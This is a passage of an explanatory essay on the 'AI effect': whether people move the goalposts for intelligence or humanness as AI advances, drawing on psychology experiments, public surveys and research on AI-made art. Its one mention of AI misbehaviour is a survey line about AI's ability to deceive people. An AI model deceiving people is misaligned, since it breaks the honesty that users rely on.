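Santoro and Monin asked people what is essential to being human, not what takes intelligence. Their SPSP summary connects the two by comparing AI to pocket calculators. Calculators made mental algebra irrelevant to demonstrating true intelligence, they write, and AI is probably changing what people consider essential to being truly human. The change they attribute to calculators is the older AI effect. It is plausible that the same people revise their views of both intelligence and humanness, but the experiments can't show this.

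The difference can matter in practice. Béchard reports that an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI requires an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A panelist who came to see love as the core of humanity after reading about AI would have no reason to vote differently, because the definition is about work.

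### More weight for love, or less for logic

The following ratings are invented, but they show why it matters which group of attributes changes.

| | Distinctive | Shared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading about AI | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Distinctive ratings rise | 5.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Shared ratings fall | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Santoro and Monin found that people who learned about AI advances gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes as essential to being human, but did not give lower ratings to attributes that humans share with AI, such as logic. Either change would widen the gap between the two sets of ratings, but only lower ratings for the shared attributes would mean that people had downgraded what machines can do, as critics did with chess.

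People can also move the goalposts by adding requirements. In Béchard's description of AGI, beating humans at one thing was no longer enough after Deep Blue and AlphaGo, and a machine also had to solve PhD-level math, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market. People can add such requirements without belittling chess. If they treat love and humor as further requirements for a machine to count as humanlike, the AI Effect is an example of this. But Santoro and Monin asked participants to rate what is essential to humans and didn't ask what a machine would have to do.

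The lack of a detected fall in the shared ratings also doesn't prove that they stayed the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the estimated change is −0.05 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to +0.05. This result is not statistically significant, but it is compatible with a drop of 0.15, three-quarters as large as the rise in the table. To rule out a meaningful drop, researchers would have to decide beforehand on the smallest drop that would matter, then show that the interval excludes drops of that size or larger.

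### From one article to a milestone

Moving the goalposts means changing a standard after AI meets it, but in these experiments the attributes that gained importance were ones that participants thought AI was still far from having. Nobody seems to have asked people how much a particular attribute matters both before and after AI mastered it. Cha and colleagues studied a real milestone, AI's defeat of a Go champion, but they found that it threatened people's view of humans as rational, which is not the same as a changed standard.

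The Winograd schema challenge would have been a good opportunity to test this. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) says that researchers proposed it in 2012 as a set of questions that are easy for people and hard for machines. One question states that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too big," and asks which of the two is too big. By 2020, several systems could handle such questions. If someone had asked the public in 2012 and again in 2020 how much understanding these questions require, we would know whether the answer changed. They would also have needed to ask about similar tasks that AI had not mastered, since opinions can drift over eight years for many reasons.

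Researchers still have another opportunity to see whether people move the goalposts. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers which jobs AI could do at a human level without subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view. Most of the public thought AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No task on the list got that answer from most of the AI researchers. If people come to agree that AI writes complex books well, they can keep to the standard the public gave in 2024 and conclude that AI has subjective experience, or they can decide that writing such books never required it. If they decide the latter, researchers could observe the older AI effect as it happens.

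### Does the effect last, and is it growing?

Monin argues that constant news about AI is making the effect grow, but this argument works only if the effects of many mentions add up. If the ratings rise only while people have AI in mind, constant news might sustain the increase without adding to it.

Distinctiveness threat, the supposed cause of the effect, seems to be common. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 64.4 percent of Americans agreed that AI would make it "too difficult to say what is human and what is not." That sounds much like distinctiveness threat, although some of them may have been thinking of fake photographs rather than human nature.

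The ratings from participants who read no article may already serve as a baseline for testing whether the effect has grown. If Monin is right, similar people who read no article today should rate the distinctive attributes higher than those participants did.

### Prejudice or better understanding?

Pothos and Widdows consider two reasons people might demote abilities that machines master. One is that "we just rig the game to retain a perception of superiority." The other is that people revise their tests because they now understand intelligence better.

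In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett wondered whether wishful thinking or fear made people insist that Deep Blue's brute-force search was nothing like what went on in Kasparov's head. The claim annoyed him, and he saw no evidence yet that the two methods were so different. As far as anyone knows, he argued, Kasparov's brain is also a massively parallel search engine, with excellent rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising moves. Saying that Kasparov uses "insight" only means that he doesn't know how he finds good moves. Dennett also quoted a New York Times editorial from the week of the match, which looked for human uniqueness in creativity, consciousness, moral judgment and even the ability to be intimidated by Deep Blue. The editorial said it was "nice to think" that such things were beyond machines, and Dennett asked why that was nice.

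But some revisions are well founded. When Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed chess as a challenge for machines in 1950, people generally believed that playing it well required thinking. Shannon argued that brute force would produce a weak player at best. These were factual assumptions, and Pothos and Widdows point out that the second proved wrong. Once a program that can do nothing else plays superb chess, it is reasonable to conclude that chess is a poor test of general intelligence. In the older AI effect, according to *AI Evaluation* (2014), people usually stop treating a task as an AI problem because a machine has solved it without full-fledged intelligence.

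The same reasoning applies to IQ tests. People who do well on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, tend to be good at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that this link depends on how human minds work. A machine could solve every matrix perfectly and fail at everything else. The test is still a good one for people, but it wouldn't measure the same thing in that machine.

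This defense depends on the machine being narrow. Tim van Gelder, the philosopher who wrote *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, mocked the "face-saving" excuses for Kasparov's defeat and thought that Deep Blue had some intelligence. Yet he also concluded that chess had been the easy problem, and that the hard one, common sense, might take centuries. The classic example of common sense was conversation. Less than thirty years later, in an experiment that Pothos and Widdows cite, judges asked to pick the human chose GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of cases. Conversation is much harder than chess to dismiss as a narrow trick that never required common sense, because a chatbot that converses well can also pass exams and write programs, whereas Deep Blue couldn't even play checkers.

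It also matters whether a machine could meet the new standard. A machine could become good at many different things, but it may not be able to do them the way a human brain does. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns that using human cognition as the yardstick can lead to standards that "no non-human system could meet."

None of this quite justifies what Santoro and Monin's participants did. We may learn something about logic from a machine's success at it, but we learn nothing about love. Study 5 only mentioned progress in AI, so participants learned nothing about how AI works. A better understanding of these attributes can therefore hardly explain the result, although that doesn't prove that wounded pride does.

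An experiment could test whether people revise their standards to protect human status or because they understand the task better. It would tell some people only that a machine has mastered a task, and tell others how the machine does it and what else it can do. If better understanding is the reason, people should rate the task as less essential to being human after learning that the machine is narrow, but not after learning that it is versatile. If they are protecting human status, they should lower their rating after hearing only that the machine has mastered the task, especially if they care a lot about human uniqueness, and lower it even more if the machine is versatile.

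### The same artwork by a different maker

Research on art comes closest to testing whether people shift their standards, because researchers can keep the achievement the same. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 1,708 people and found that they liked the same artwork less, saw it as less creative and felt less awe when they believed AI had made it. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

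Unlike in the AI Effect, people here downgrade something a machine has done. Millet and colleagues interpret this as people defending their shaken belief that creativity belongs to humans. People could also just be consistent, since anyone who believes that only humans are creative has to conclude that a machine's painting isn't creative. Strictly speaking, they are also applying a double standard to people and machines, rather than changing a standard after a machine met it.

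*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing that Raj, Berg and Seamans ran with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Believing that AI had written or helped write a text lowered evaluations modestly, by 6.2 percent on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg teaches. The researchers tried humanizing the AI and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. Readers mainly seemed to find the writing less authentic. The researchers leave open whether the penalty will last as AI writing becomes common.

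Outside experiments, people often don't know who made a picture. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports on an online test from 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. Most also named a favorite. They believed their favorite was human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while other people believed the same pictures were human-made 54.6 percent of the time. The association between favoring a picture and believing it was human-made was about equally strong for AI-made and human-made favorites.

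Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made picture as their favorite, and 80 percent of those believed a human had made it. So their dislike of AI art did not come from a standard that AI pictures always fail to meet. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may take being moved by a picture as evidence that a human made it. They can't rule out the reverse, that people enjoy a picture more because they already believe a human made it. In a separate dataset, however, 230 people rated each poem before judging who wrote it, and they again tended to attribute the poems they rated higher to humans.

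When such people learn that AI made a picture, they could think better of AI art or worse of the picture. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people rated an image without knowing who had made it, then rated it lower once they learned that AI had. This is the finding here that most resembles moving the goalposts, because the image had already met the viewers' standard. But the viewers weren't necessarily being unfair. People value the effort behind a work and its connection to its maker, and learning that AI made it is relevant to both. Lowering their opinion of the composition or the use of color would be harder to defend.

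### Do the two groups of attributes still hold?

Santoro and Monin sorted their attributes before ChatGPT was released, and they acknowledge in their SPSP summary that AI is coming to share more of the "distinctly human" ones. Recent surveys suggest that the public still sees a large gap between humans and AI in the capacity to feel. Dreksler and colleagues found that the median member of the public gave a 5 percent chance that AI already had subjective experience in 2024, and a 60 percent chance that it would by 2100. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, reports that many Americans readily recognize that AI can't experience genuine emotions, while just under half correctly assess its ability to deceive people.

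Morality also still seems to be among the distinctive attributes. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adult citizens from around the start of June, three-quarters considered AI incapable of making ethical decisions (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). People are more willing to blame machines, though. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, participants considered a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. Santoro and Monin's item, "being moral," could mean either that something can be held responsible for doing wrong or that it is capable of being good.

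These surveys don't cover humor, personality or relationships. People's views of these attributes may be the most likely to have changed, since chatbots now joke, speak in a recognizable style and keep people company. People also disagree about whether AI is a passive tool or something like a human mind. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) found that this is one of three main debates about AI, based on 57 interviews with AI professionals and millions of news articles and social media posts.

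Repeating Study 1 would show which attributes have moved between the distinctively human and shared groups. If people now think that AI is nearly as capable of humor as humans are, then humor has become a shared attribute. If people do move the goalposts, they should then start to consider a sense of humor less essential to being human.
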